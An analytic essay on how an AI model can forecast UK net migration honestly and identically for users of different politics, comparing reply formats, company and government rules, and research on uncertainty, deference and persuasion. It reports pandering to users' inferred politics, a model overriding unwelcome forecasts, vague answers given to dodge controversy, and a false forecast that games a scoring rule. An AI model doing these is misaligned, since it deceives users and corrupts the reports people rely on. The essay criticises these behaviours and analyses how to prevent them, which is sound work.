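1. One model call turns the user's message into an exact question, using the standard measure, and lists any evidence the user has supplied. It drops the political remarks.
2. A fresh copy, with no access to the user's message, memory, name or location, searches for evidence and returns a probability, a range and the strongest reasons on each side.
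3. A final call writes the reply for this user. Ordinary software checks that the numbers in the reply match those from step 2.

The software check stops the last model from overriding an unwelcome forecast, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did. The company can also store the forecast from step 2 and reuse it until new data arrive, so everyone who asks the net migration question that week gets the same number, without random variation between runs.

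The assistant can still pander in step 1, by choosing a different measure for each user, or in step 3, by giving each user only the reasons they would like. Pandering in step 1 is fairly easy to detect, because that step produces a short text that testers can compare between users. The design also uses more computing and makes the user wait longer, and like consistency training, it does nothing to make the forecast accurate.

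### When the user's message holds evidence

Hiding the whole message from the forecaster would also hide anything useful in it. In the earlier example, a university admissions officer's report of a jump in deposits justified raising an estimate from 30% to 46%. Without that report, the forecaster stays at 30%, which worsens its expected Brier score by about 0.026, slightly more than telling a user 45% when the evidence supports 30%.

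Discarding a bare opinion hurts accuracy much less. A typical partisan's prediction justified a move of little more than one point, so ignoring it adds about 0.0002 to the expected score. Step 1 should therefore pass on what users have observed and leave out what they expect or want. For example, it would pass on "A person who works in university admissions reports that deposits from overseas students are up by a third" but leave out "migration is obviously about to explode."

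Some messages are harder to divide. The officer's job makes the report credible but also hints at the officer's politics. A user may also combine a local observation with a complaint, as in "the hotels round here are filling up with migrants again". Testers can check such cases by attributing the same observation to people whose jobs let them observe the trend equally well but have different political associations, and seeing whether the forecast changes.

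The same problem is harder to see with training methods. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much, and their tests for this were not exhaustive. Bhalla and Gligorić report that their longer prompt does not suppress a model's response to genuine evidence. A developer can read the output of step 1 to see whether it included the deposits, but needs a separate test to find out whether a retrained model still takes them into account.

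## What the answer should contain

An assistant that makes the same forecast for every user must still decide how much of it to include in the reply. For the running question, the forecast is a 35% chance of a rise, with a median of 50,000 and an 80% range from −40,000 to 140,000. The assistant could refuse to forecast, summarize what each side says, give only a number, give the number with a range and reasons, or give a separate forecast for each policy the government might adopt.

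### Five replies to the net migration question

A refusal might read:

> I can't predict future migration, because it depends on government policy and world events. The Office for National Statistics will publish the figure in late November 2027.

No published figure can prove a refusal to forecast wrong, but that is almost its only advantage. Refusing may also be unfair, since some of the systems in Timoneda's audit refused some users and answered others. Refusal is more appropriate for a question of values, such as whether 50,000 people would be too many.

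A survey of both sides might read:

> The Office for Budget Responsibility expects net migration to recover over the next few years, but some commentators expect more people to leave Britain than arrive. Supporters of tighter rules say the recent fall shows that the rules work, while critics say it is harming hospitals and universities.

Each user will recognise their own side's argument here and may think the reply fair. They also learn who is forecasting what. But the assistant doesn't say which forecast it finds more convincing, and its last two sentences discuss whether the fall was good, which the users didn't ask.

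The bare number is the shortest reply:

> About 50,000, so no.

A council that has to enter one figure in a spreadsheet can use this answer. But the published figure has only about a 6% chance of falling within 5,000 of the forecast, and the "no" has a 35% chance of being wrong. A user who dislikes the number can examine only the assistant's motives.

With a range and reasons, the reply becomes:

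> Probably not, as I think there's about a 35% chance of a figure above 77,000. My central estimate is 50,000, and there's an 80% chance that the first official figure will be between −40,000 (more people leaving than arriving) and 140,000. The main reason to expect a fall is that the second half of 2025, when net migration was higher, will drop out of the annual total. The main reason to expect a rise is that departures should shrink once the people who came around 2023 have left or settled.

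An answer that gives a range and reasons takes longer to read, and a hostile reader can call the range evasive or quote whichever end suits them. But it answers both parts of the question, and users can check the reasons.

Finally, the assistant could make its forecast conditional on policy. The percentages here are the illustrative ones from the earlier example:

> The chance of a rise depends partly on whether ministers soon make migrants who are already here wait longer for permanent residence. I'd put it at 20% if they do and 40% if they don't.

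Two people who disagree about what Labour will do can both accept this reply, which makes it look fair. It also shows them that policy determines less than they might think, because even someone who knew exactly what ministers would do would still put the chance of a rise at 20% or 40%. On its own, though, the reply leaves the user to work out the overall chance, and it quickly becomes unwieldy, since three undecided yes-or-no policies would require eight forecasts.

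One rough way to compare the replies is by what users believe after reading them. Suppose one user initially thinks a rise is 70% likely and another thinks it is 20% likely. A refusal changes neither view. After a reply that surveys the forecasts, each user adopts the one they prefer, so the first moves to 62%, based on the OBR's projected rise, and the second to 14%, based on arrivals and departures being in balance. Both take "50,000, so no" to be 95% certain. Both believe the reply with the range, and both apply their own view of the government to the conditional forecasts. The penalty is the amount these beliefs add to the expected Brier score, averaged over the two users, if the evidence supports a 35% chance of a rise.

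| Reply | User who expected a rise | User who expected a fall | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70% | 20% | 0.0725 |
| Survey of both sides | 62% | 14% | 0.0585 |
| Bare number | 5% | 5% | 0.0900 |
| Number with range and reasons | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Conditional forecasts | 38% | 24% | 0.0065 |

The bare number comes last only because these invented readers take it so literally. If they allowed a 20% chance of a rise, its penalty would be 0.0225. The penalty of zero is also too low, because partisans won't simply accept what an assistant tells them. But even if each moves only halfway from their own view to 35%, the average penalty is 0.018, a quarter of the penalty for a refusal.

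A number with a range and reasons is therefore the best default. Conditional forecasts are worth adding when people who agree about the evidence still disagree about what the government will do, as they do here.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to keep its uncertainty calibrated even when this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies, and to sound neither more nor less confident than it is. Claude may therefore forecast 50,000 even though the OBR's projection implies a much higher figure. The bare number makes Claude sound too sure, and the survey makes it sound as if it had no view, so both misstate its confidence.

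They also class "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty. An assistant is being cowardly if it has a 35% forecast but, because the subject is migration, replies that experts disagree. Saying that it can't find the November figures, when it can't, isn't cowardice, because the definition depends on motive.

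Under a later passage on political topics, Claude should by default lean towards balanced information, keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The assistant can follow this by withholding its opinion on whether migration is too high, while still giving the number and including the competing perspectives in its reasons. Someone could read the passage as a request for the survey instead, because there is no empirical consensus about net migration in 2027, but under the same passage Claude should also be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics.

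Companies that build products on Claude can tell it not to give a balanced answer. An app for debate practice could have Claude list only the reasons to expect a rise, provided its users know the list is one-sided. The company couldn't have Claude change the 35% to 60%, because Askell and colleagues don't allow companies to make Claude give false information that could deceive users.

They also suggest imagining 1,000 people who all send the same message, since how Claude answers one of them is in effect a policy for everyone. The exercise is useful for deciding how to treat identity cues. It is very hard to defend a policy of telling 70,000 to 500 people who complain about the borders and 30,000 to 500 who complain about hospitals, even if each answer might look harmless in its own conversation.

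### OpenAI's rules for GPT

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear.

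The model should not give a conservative's forecast just because a user says "Labour has lost control of the borders." It can write a one-sided argument if the user explicitly asks for one, for example with "Make the case that migration will rise."

Much of this was already in place a year earlier, in the October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). That text distinguished defaults that only an explicit instruction could override from weaker "guidelines" that context or a user's history could override. In it, OpenAI also committed to never letting personalisation in ChatGPT override anything stronger than a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older one and found no change in the group of principles that contains this commitment.

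If only an explicit request can override objectivity, it must be stronger than a guideline, so ChatGPT's memory of a user's politics shouldn't affect a forecast at all. By that reading, even the small shift that the Princeton audit found with memory on falls short of OpenAI's own standard. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

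The main change to OpenAI's Model Spec for the running question is a new section on context. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) explains that the model should carry over preferences from earlier conversations but keep what users said separate from what it inferred about them. ChatGPT should give a range with every estimate, without a reminder, if the user once asked for that. If it has inferred from two complaints about asylum hotels that the user votes Conservative, it should treat that as a guess.

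日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI also changed the heading "Seek the truth together", which was still in the August 2026 version, to "Be honest and transparent". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had described the older section as being about helping users make their own best decisions and not steering them with an agenda. The new heading seems a slightly better fit for forecasts, because an assistant can avoid steering users by telling them nothing. OpenAI also added a warning against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture, as the last two sentences of the survey do.

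Mowshowitz considers the old and new Specs similar in practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. For contested forecasts, which are hard cases, both companies' rules favour a number with honest uncertainty, but neither set defines how wide a range can get before it becomes a way of avoiding the question.

### Federal rules in the United States

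On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, explained how agencies should apply them:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
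- **Ideological neutrality:** the model does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force from that date until 11 December 2027, when it lapses unless the budget director extends it. The guidance covers models that agencies buy, not the chatbots the public uses. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

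These conditions don't prohibit a forecast just because one party dislikes it. The truth-seeking condition even favours a number with a range when good sources conflict. For example, an analyst at a federal agency might ask about American net migration in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office puts it at about +400,000, while Edelberg and colleagues put it below zero. Giving either number alone would hide the contradiction, which the model is supposed to acknowledge.

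The neutrality condition permits partisan judgements that a user has prompted, so a vendor could argue that a user's complaint about the border prompted a matching answer. The truth-seeking condition mostly closes this loophole, since two different forecasts from the same evidence can't both be the model's truthful answer.

Enforcement is the greater risk. Vought told agencies to give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and to write contracts that let them cancel if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that companies could lose contracts if their models appear to break the rules. Suppose an employee of the Department of Homeland Security asks whether 2.5 million illegal immigrants left the country, as the department claimed, and the assistant explains that the figure probably counts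 deportations twice, as Edelberg and colleagues concluded. The employee could report that answer as biased. The vendor would have good evidence to defend it, but making the assistant vaguer would be easier than arguing, and people rarely complain about a vague answer.

Vendors can protect themselves better by testing whether a forecast changes when they swap cues about the user's identity. The guidance lets agencies request the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. If the forecast is the same each time, the vendor can show that it doesn't depend on who is asking.

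### How people take a number with a range

An assistant can probably admit uncertainty without losing much of its users' trust. In the best-known test of this, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, some of them with a numerical range or a verbal warning about uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words.

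This suggests that "50,000, with a range from −40,000 to 140,000" would reduce trust less than "50,000, though this is uncertain". However, the figures in the study described the present or the past. People may be less forgiving of a forecast whose range runs from net departures to almost double the current level.

In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects on readers, while reports that experts disagreed tended to have negative ones. This is a reason against answering with a survey of both sides' views.

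People can also use the numbers. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature, and they lost less trust when a forecast was wrong.

An answer that says "probably not" should always include the probability, such as 35%, because readers' politics can affect how they interpret the words. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) found that people's interpretations of phrases such as "very likely" in reports on climate change varied with their ideology and their views on the climate. Adding the numerical meaning to the phrase made readers more consistent.

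Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. If this carries over to forecasts, an assistant should present the 35% as its own estimate rather than say generally that the future is unclear.

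Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that longer explanations make people more confident in the answers even when the answers are no better. It may therefore be better for the assistant to give one strong reason on each side than five.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate chatbots' answers to political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the models leaned left. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them. A developer who trains an assistant to *seem* fair could therefore end up with one that surveys both sides. The study's questions were about policy, where ambivalence may be appropriate. Nobody seems to have tested whether partisans find an unwelcome forecast less biased when it comes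 with a range and reasons.

### When balance misleads

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. Koehler (2016) found that it can distort what people believe. He told participants how many economists on a panel agreed and disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those participants were worse at telling lopsided issues from divided ones, even though everyone had seen the same counts.

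In the net migration example, surveying the views of the OBR and the pessimists does little harm because the evidence is fairly close. A reader who averaged their 62% and 14% would get 38%, which is almost the right answer. But suppose a party spokesperson makes an unsupported prediction that net migration will return to 300,000 by next June. The assistant built its forecast by giving four methods equal weight, and the spokesperson might ask for equal treatment. Adding 300,000 as a fifth centre would raise the average from about 52,000 to 101,000 and the chance of a rise from 35% to about 64%, changing the answer from "probably not" to "probably".

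Each of the four methods had a supporting argument. A claim without one deserves less weight, whichever party makes it. If the user asks about the 300,000 figure, the assistant can still mention it and explain why it thinks that figure is very unlikely.

A serious objection to leaving people out is that official sources can be wrong and outsiders right, as happened with the forecasts for the year to June 2026. Politicians also put pressure on statisticians. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and said, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. Argentina's government went further and interfered with its price statistics for years. By 2012, official inflation was about 10%, while private economists estimated it at about 25%.

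These cases are good reasons to judge a source by its record and independence, but not to give each party's claim the same weight. Argentina's private economists deserved attention because they had collected prices, and critics who merely disliked the government would not have. The Argentine case also shows why the exact question matters. A forecaster should have said about 10% if asked for the *published* inflation rate and about 25% if asked how fast shop prices would rise. The running question is about the first figure the ONS publishes, so a user who distrusts the ONS can still accept the forecast and treat the true level of migration as a separate matter.

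When an assistant departs from an official forecast, it should name that forecast and explain the gap. In this case, it could add:

> The OBR's October projection implies about 142,000 for the same year. My forecast is lower mainly because the OBR started from an estimate of 120,000 for the year to June 2026, which the Office for National Statistics has since put at 77,000. The OBR also expects fewer British and EU citizens to leave, and there's little sign of that so far.

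A user who thinks British emigration is about to fall now knows which part of the forecast to dispute and which way changing it would move the forecast.

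## How much authority an assistant should claim

A source has epistemic authority if people have reason to believe what it says without checking it themselves. Few users can redo the calculation behind a 35% chance that UK net migration will rise, so an assistant that states this figure needs some of that authority. How much it should claim depends on how accurate its forecasts are, whether they involve value judgements, and what happens when millions of people hear the same number.

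### Whether a forecaster can stay out of values

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of a harmful mistake in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

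An assistant that answers "About 50,000, so no" has accepted the hypothesis that there will be no rise, which has a 65% probability. Whether 65% is enough depends on who is asking. At a 35% chance of a rise, an organisation should prepare if being caught unprepared would be more than about 1.9 times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. A council for which the two are equally bad shouldn't prepare, so a flat "no" is adequate for it. The same answer would mislead a university for which being unprepared is three times as bad, because the university should prepare.

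Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded from cases like this that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of vaccine that may contain live polio virus. A physician might want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet might want to give it to a pet monkey, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. If the scientist gives them the probability instead, each can decide based on their own stakes. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, since it would be too strict for anyone with less at stake. On this view, the assistant should say 35% and leave the decisions to the university and the council.

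Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 35% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 35%, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that this was one of the most serious objections to his view.

The migration forecast partly supports Rudner. The forecaster gave four methods equal weight, and another careful forecaster could have arrived at 25% or 50%. More work on departures might have narrowed that gap, and whether the work was worth doing depends on how much harm a poor estimate would cause. A value judgement therefore affected how carefully the forecaster worked, but it gave no reason to prefer a higher or lower number.

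Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, sides with Rudner and adds that value judgements can enter before anybody calculates a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and disagreed about how much cancer they showed. Wrongly calling a doubtful slide healthy makes weak regulation more likely, while wrongly calling it cancerous makes needless regulation more likely. Migration statisticians face similar doubtful cases when they decide how many recent arrivals to count as long-term migrants before they have been in the country for a year. An assistant that uses the resulting figure can't remove that choice by putting a range around the figure. But because the running question is about the published figure, the assistant only has to predict the statisticians'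 choice, not endorse it.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele extends Rudner's argument to how advisers report their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses a fixed scale of words, on which "unlikely" means a probability of up to 33% and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. A 35% chance of a rise is therefore "about as likely as not", but a 32% chance is "unlikely". A forecaster who isn't sure which side of the line an estimate falls on has to consider which misunderstanding would be worse. Giving the number avoids most of this problem, but somebody still has to choose how finely to round.

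The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended the value-free ideal against such arguments. He suggests that an adviser can hedge a claim, not necessarily with a probability, until it is as certain as the everyday facts that nobody questions. For migration, the adviser might say, "If these four methods deserve equal weight, and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 70,000, the chance of a rise is 35%." Nobody can reasonably dispute this because it is arithmetic, but it doesn't answer the user's question about what will happen. The adviser could also say that net migration will be between minus a million and plus a million, which is almost certain but too vague to be much use. Deciding how much to hedge means weighing the harm of being wrong against the harm of being uninformative, which is also a value judgement. Betz's method works well for the assumptions behind a forecast,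 which the assistant can state and let the user vary, but it can't replace the forecast.

Rudner and Douglas seem right that no forecast is completely free of values, and Jeffrey seems right about what to do in practice. The remaining value judgments concern effort, rounding and wording, which an assistant can settle the same way for everyone. Douglas distinguishes values from evidence, so her argument doesn't justify moving a forecast from 35% to 45% because a rise would help the party the assistant thinks is better.

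There is also a democratic argument for aiming at value-free forecasts, even if nobody fully achieves them. Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, attributes it to the sociologist W.E.B. Du Bois. The argument is that voters need science they can trust, and they would stop trusting scientists they suspected of adjusting results for a cause, even a good one. Du Bois campaigned for civil rights all his life, so he can hardly have meant that researchers should have no politics.

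If a user asks what ministers *should* do about migration, the assistant has to bring in values openly. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier, 2021) recommends that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages for different goals. The assistant could outline one package for reducing arrivals and another for staffing hospitals, and should base both on the same forecasts.

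### Whether users should defer completely

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when people recognise an authority, they should adopt its belief in place of their own reasons. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces this idea to Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces a person's own reasons for acting. The main argument for Zagzebski's view is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you wrong more often. Critics hold the *total evidence* view, on which an authority's word is strong evidence that people should combine with whatever else they know.

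An example with invented figures shows when each side is right. Suppose an assistant's forecasts of net migration have a typical error (standard deviation) of 60,000 and a user's guesses have one of 120,000. The table shows how the typical error of the user's final belief depends on the weight given to the user's guess and on whether the two sets of errors are correlated.

| Weight on the user's own guess | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
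|---|---|---|
| None (complete deference) | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 20% | 54,000 | 63,000 |
| 50% | 67,000 | 79,000 |

If the user's errors are unrelated to the assistant's, the user does best by keeping a little weight on their own guess, as the total evidence view implies. But giving both forecasts equal weight is worse than deferring completely to the assistant. If the user's guess comes from the same news the assistant has read, their errors will be correlated, and at a correlation of 0.5 the best weight on the user's guess is zero. Complete deference is therefore a good rule for a user with no separate information, but it would be a bad rule for the university admissions officer who has seen deposits jump.

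Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues for a total evidence view of AI in particular. A person who gives up their own reasons for a human expert's can usually find out something about the expert's reasons, but an opaque system may offer only an output. It may also show no hesitation when it is wrong, and its success elsewhere can make users assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange proposes that people defer to a reliable AI by default but withhold deference in four situations:

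- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI probably hasn't considered.

A user has several reasons not to defer fully to an assistant's migration forecast. No public record shows how reliable any assistant is on such questions. On the related subject of elections, the Center for Information Technology Policy cites findings that chatbots sometimes invented races or misidentified candidates. Audits have found that answers to political questions change with the user's politics. The Office for Budget Responsibility's older projection also implies a higher figure. By Lange's test, a user should take the 35% seriously but not treat it as conclusive. Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify for full deference, and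 thinks narrow, clinically tested systems for reading medical scans come closest.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, so people don't necessarily give AI too little weight. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. An assistant that tells everybody to "do your own research" would give some users bad advice.

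### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands a subject much better than the people who rely on it, and passes that knowledge on by telling them. Language models may not know, understand or intend anything, so they would not count as authorities however accurate they were. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) proposes changing this definition. On his account, people defer to a source when they treat facts about it, such as its outputs, as strong enough indicators of truth to settle what to believe. A sufficiently reliable chatbot could then qualify as an epistemic authority.

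Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings would count as an authority on the tree's age because they reliably indicate it. Bell would leave the definition alone and reason about an AI *as if* it were a human informant, except where the differences between them matter to the question. This approach is useful for forecasts because we already know much about when to believe human forecasters.

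Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, offers two arguments against Hauswald. The first is that language models may produce "bullshit", a philosopher's term for statements made without concern for whether they are true. The second is that the models can't take responsibility for what they say. The first argument is weaker for a system trained to make calibrated forecasts, because its training rewards it for tracking the truth, whether or not it cares about the truth. The second is harder to answer. If a human forecaster misleads a council, the council can demand an explanation, and the forecaster's reputation suffers. An assistant has nothing comparable to lose, so the accountability has to come from the company behind it.

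Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI can't be an expert by itself, but that people and AI together can be both an expert and an authority. Boisseau goes further in *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon* and complains that people "unscrupulously" present such systems as able to make predictions. Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to another of Boisseau's papers in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They argue that nobody needs to show that AI *is* an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. They also think something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

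For a user deciding what to believe about net migration, much of this dispute is about words, since people are right to believe a thermometer even though it isn't an expert. The kind of question matters more. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that medical AI isn't an authority, because it finds accurate correlations but medicine also requires knowledge of causes. An assistant can forecast next year's total without knowing causes, but it needs to know them to claim that a longer wait for permanent residence will reduce migration. It could therefore earn authority on the 35% figure and still have little on the policy's effects.

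### The case for a plain answer

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people usually hold each other. It proposes that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. If users could rely on that standard, they would learn more from AI and waste less effort checking it.

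An assistant can meet this standard by saying nothing, since silence isn't a falsehood. The case for stating the 35% therefore also depends on people being better off with the estimate, which they usually are. People who ask where migration is heading will form an expectation anyway, perhaps from politicians with an interest in the answer. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults, which it fails to do if it withholds a forecast for fear that they will believe it too readily.

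Evans and colleagues also warn that, under their proposal, whoever decides what counts as a falsehood could use that power for censorship or propaganda. Forecasts of contested trends are less open to this abuse than most political claims, because a published figure eventually shows whether each forecast was right.

### The case for restraint

A newspaper columnist who misjudges migration misleads some readers, and other columnists make different mistakes. An assistant with millions of users can mislead all of them in the same direction at once. Suppose 300 councils of equal size each forecast how many school places they will need, with a typical error of 20%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the national total is typically off by only about 1.2%. If every council switches to an assistant whose forecasts are 10% too low, each council's typical error halves, so each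 has good reason to switch. But the national total is then 10% too low, which makes the overall shortage worse.

Using several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

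People's views may also converge too early. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 Swiss students to estimate quantities such as the annual number of murders in Switzerland. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers became more alike and they became more confident, but they were no more accurate as a group. A forecast that every user hears could have a similar effect. The admissions officer might see that the assistant expects a fall and decide that the jump in deposits isn't worth mentioning, so nobody else would learn of it.

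Another objection is that the assistant lacks democratic legitimacy. Voters didn't elect it or the company that trained it, and they can't remove either. The OBR's forecasters aren't elected, but Parliament created their office and can question them. The objection is strongest where the assistant makes value judgments, such as choosing a default measure or deciding which policies to treat as realistic. It is weaker against the forecast itself, because voters don't choose next year's net migration figure.

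Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can be completely neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because bias enters through training data, algorithms and how people use the system. They think developers can still approximate neutrality, and describe eight techniques, including refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views, being open about bias, and giving users a choice of diverse AI systems. For a forecast, refusing and presenting a range of views both give up useful information, while openness has almost no downside. Diversity of systems is the only one of these techniques that also addresses shared errors.

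These arguments support showing the range, inviting users to contribute what they know, and mentioning other forecasts that differ. They don't support lowering the 35% or making it vague, since giving millions of people a vague answer also has effects.

### How much chatbots change minds

Chatbots can shift political opinions when somebody instructs them to. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were about 10 points. Even the smaller American effects were larger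 than those video advertisements typically have.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence rather than psychological tricks, but some of those claims were wrong. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with information, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

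A model pushed to produce a great many facts may run out of accurate ones, so the result doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. For forecasts, it suggests that developers shouldn't reward an assistant for being believed, and that users should be wary of a reply with 15 statistics in it.

In both studies, researchers instructed the chatbots to argue for a side and mostly measured people's opinions. An assistant that answers a question about net migration isn't trying to persuade anyone, and nobody knows how much its forecast would change people's expectations. Changing them is the purpose of a good forecast. The experiments are a reason to worry about slanted or wrong forecasts, because the features that make a good answer convincing, such as a precise number and relevant evidence, would also make a bad one convincing.

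### Forecasts that change what they predict

A migration forecast, unlike a weather forecast, could affect what it predicts if ministers react to it. Publishing a forecast can make it less likely to come true (*self-defeating*) or more likely (*self-fulfilling*). In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people respond to it, provided the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast and stays within limits, and the forecaster knows how people will respond. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about elections in the same year.

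Suppose net migration would be 150,000 if nobody published a forecast, but ministers respond to any forecast above 100,000 by cutting migration by half of the excess. (The numbers are invented.) If the published forecast is x, the outcome is

150,000 − ½(x − 100,000)

A forecaster who publishes 150,000 will look incompetent when the outcome is 125,000. Setting the outcome equal to the forecast gives about 133,000. If the forecaster publishes that number, ministers cut about 17,000 and the forecast is right.

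The method fails if the response is sudden. Suppose ministers ignore any forecast up to 100,000 but impose a cap that cuts migration by 60,000 if the forecast is higher. A forecast of 150,000 then triggers the cap and migration is 90,000, while a forecast of 90,000 triggers no cap and migration is 150,000, so no single number can be right. This is plausible in Britain, where 100,000 was a political target for years. The forecaster can still say "90,000 with a cap and 150,000 without one", which remains true whatever ministers do.

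Influence over the outcome also undermines scoring rules meant to keep forecasters honest. Suppose the chance of some event is 20% plus half of whatever probability the assistant announces. The honest forecast is 40%, because announcing 40% makes the chance 40%. Its expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. If the assistant announces 0%, the chance falls to 20% and the expected score to 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes the event more predictable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem in general. Developers can avoid it by training on questions whose outcomes the model's answers could not have affected.

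The best evidence that forecasts can change behaviour comes from research on elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that people were more certain who would win when they saw a candidate's probability of winning than when they saw the projected share of the vote. Some people confused the probability with the vote share. In a simulated election with money at stake, people were less likely to vote when the stated probability made the result look settled. The size of any effect on turnout in real elections is uncertain, but an assistant that gives election forecasts should probably include the expected margin along with the probability.

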